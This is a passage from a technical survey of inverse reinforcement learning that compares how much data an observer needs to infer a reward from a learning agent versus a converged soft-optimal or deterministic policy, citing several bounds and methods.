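An observer of a slow gradient learner can get a stronger signal by comparing policies several updates apart. With a learning rate of 0.1, the log-odds in A move by 0.140 after ten steps, compared with 0.0125 after one. The observer can estimate the ten-step change to within 10% from about 41,000 visits to A under each policy, while the one-step change requires 5.1 million.

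However, the gradient changes from step to step. If the observer treats the ten steps as one step with a learning rate of 1, it infers x = 0.12 from the change in A and x = −0.08 from the change in B, however much data it has. It can avoid this bias by simulating all ten steps for each possible value of x, but then it has to know the number and size of the learner's steps.

Waiting too long brings back the problem of rare actions. In the simulation, after ten steps, an observer who uses only the choices in B needs about 5,300 visits under each policy to estimate x to within 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the learner leaves B only about once in 4,500 visits, so the observer needs about a million visits under the later policy for the same precision.

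When the gradient hardly changes, the policies between the first and last add little. LOGEL's least-squares formula then in effect adds up the successive changes in the policy, which gives the last policy minus the first, so the estimates of all the others cancel. Fitting a straight line through all 11 policies would make some use of the others, but for the same total number of visits, the resulting estimate would have 2.5 times the variance of one based on only the first and last policies.

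Intermediate policies are still useful for testing the observer's model of the learner and, if the policy has few parameters, for supplying more equations.

The observer often has to pool data from consecutive policies because the learner doesn't stay at any of them long enough. To make the policies within a bundle less dependent on one another, Sivakumar and colleagues tested doubling the number of runs in each bundle but using only every other action, so each bundle covered a longer stretch of learning with the same amount of data. A policy trained on the inferred reward earned 54.6, compared with 57.8 for the original bundles. This suggests that pooling over too long a period makes the inferred reward less useful for training.

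### Bounds for a deterministic policy

If the observer knows that the converged learner always takes the same action in each state, one visit to a state reveals that action, but the observer still has to see every state. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) proves that learning the full set of compatible rewards can take at least as many observations as there are states, even if the observer can ask what the learner would do in any state and the environment has a simple linear structure.

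*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) presents the first methods for the standard settings that need only polynomial data and computing time. It also proves lower bounds showing that these methods use nearly as little data as possible.

Once the observer has found the compatible set, more data of the same kind cannot help. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over that set, and uses this loss to measure how uninformative the observations are. Suppose x must lie between 0 and 1. The deterministic policy in the two-state world rules out none of these values, so the safest guess is 0.5, which could still be wrong by up to 0.5 after any number of visits.

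### Bounds for a soft-optimal policy

With a soft-optimal policy, the error can shrink to zero once the observer has settled the shaping ambiguity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* considers an observer who sees N steps of one long run and knows the transition probabilities. The observer fits a policy by maximum likelihood and then selects the compatible reward with the smallest average square. If the true policy is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average squared error is at most roughly a constant times

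α² · L² · τ · [D · log(N/(τ · p_min)) + log(1/δ)]/N.

Here p_min is a lower limit on every action's probability, and L is log(1/p_min) + 2. D measures the complexity of the set of candidate policies, and τ is the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the starting point to stop affecting the run.

Rare actions seem to matter little in this bound, where p_min appears only inside logarithms, because the average weights each reward by how often the learner takes the action. At temperature 0.1, an error of 10 in x would add only about 0.00003 to the average squared error. The bound therefore doesn't contradict the visit counts, which measure the error in x itself.

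The paper also covers policies that vary smoothly over a continuous state space. If the soft action values are k times differentiable and the state has d dimensions, the squared error falls as N^(−2k/(2k + d)), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case. When k = 1, halving the squared error takes four times as much data in two dimensions and 32 times as much in eight.

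*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, avoids this dependence by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The observer knows the environment and sees n complete runs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n. If the model is correct, the KL divergence between the true and inferred distributions of runs falls at the same rate. Earlier bounds on a comparable loss for such methods fell only in proportion to 1/√n. Under the new bound, reducing that loss to a tenth would take ten times as many runs instead of 100 times as many.

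The word "fast" can mislead here, because a squared error that falls like 1/n means the error itself falls like 1/√n, as in all the visit counts above. For deterministic transitions and a correct model, the paper also proves that any observer's squared error is at least of order αd/n, so no observer can improve on the 1/n rate.

The error measure in these results gives little weight to features that hardly affect behaviour. The results require every combination of features to have some effect on behaviour, which excludes shaping, as LOGEL's full-rank condition does. The bound also applies only after a minimum number of runs, which grows as the weakest of these effects gets smaller. At temperature 0.1, x has almost no effect on behaviour, so the observer would need a very large number of runs before the fast rate applied.

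Many observers need only the difference in value between two policies, not the reward itself. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to estimate this difference from n observations with an error that falls like 1/√n and, in large samples, the smallest possible variance. They start from the log of an estimated policy and add a correction for errors in the intermediate estimates. After the correction, these errors affect the result mainly through their squares and products, so two errors of 0.1 contribute on the order of 0.01. The observer can therefore use flexible machine-learning methods that converge more slowly. But the method requires every action's probability to stay above a positive floor.

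*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the error in the estimated policy from the error in the estimated future values. It also warns that a method that relies on one action with a known reward performs worse when the learner rarely takes that action. At temperature 0.1, the converged learner stays in A on only 0.7% of its visits there, so knowing the reward for staying would be of limited use to an observer who had to estimate the transitions from the same data.

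### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The bounds for converged policies and those for learners count different data and measure different errors:

| Source | Data counted | Error measured | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* | Steps of one run | Reward, weighted by visits | Soft-optimal |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Complete runs | Feature weights, weighted by their effect on behaviour | Soft-optimal, or close to it |
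| Van der Laan and colleagues | Complete runs | Differences in policy value | Soft-optimal |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Runs of each policy | Feature weights, unweighted | Gradient steps |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Runs in a bundle | Action probabilities | Slow change |
| Guo and colleagues | Pulls of an inferior arm | That arm's mean reward | Known exploration rule |
| Petriconi and colleagues | Rounds | Believed gaps, weighted by coverage | Close to the LITE rule |

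Bounds with the same rate can imply very different amounts of data. Every error in the table of visits falls as 1/√n, but with choices in B alone, one small gradient step requires about 700 times as many visits per policy as the converged soft-optimal policy does.

The observers also start with different knowledge. The LOGEL observer has to estimate gradients from sampled runs, which adds an error to its bound that more updates cannot remove. The fast-rate bound goes to zero, but its observer knows the environment exactly. An observer of a gradient learner who also knew the environment exactly could calculate the gradients and avoid LOGEL's error.

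An observer of a converged policy can keep collecting choices from the same distribution. A learner keeps changing its policy early on, so the observer may never get the thousands of visits that a calculation requires. The source of the noise can also differ. In a bandit problem, much of the error comes from the learner's own random rewards, and the observer can't reduce it by watching more closely.

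### A comparison with equal data

A direct test would give two observers the same number of actions from one learner. One observer would see the early policies and the other only the converged policy. The main experiments on learners do not include this test. Ramponi and colleagues compared LOGEL with the method of Jacq and colleagues, which also uses data from the learner as it improves. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the policy trained on their inferred reward with the learner's own policy. Jacq and colleagues listed their scores beside those of methods that imitate experts, which used different data.

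The result would probably depend on the learner's temperature and step size, which also affect the visit counts, so an experiment with a single setting could favour either observer.
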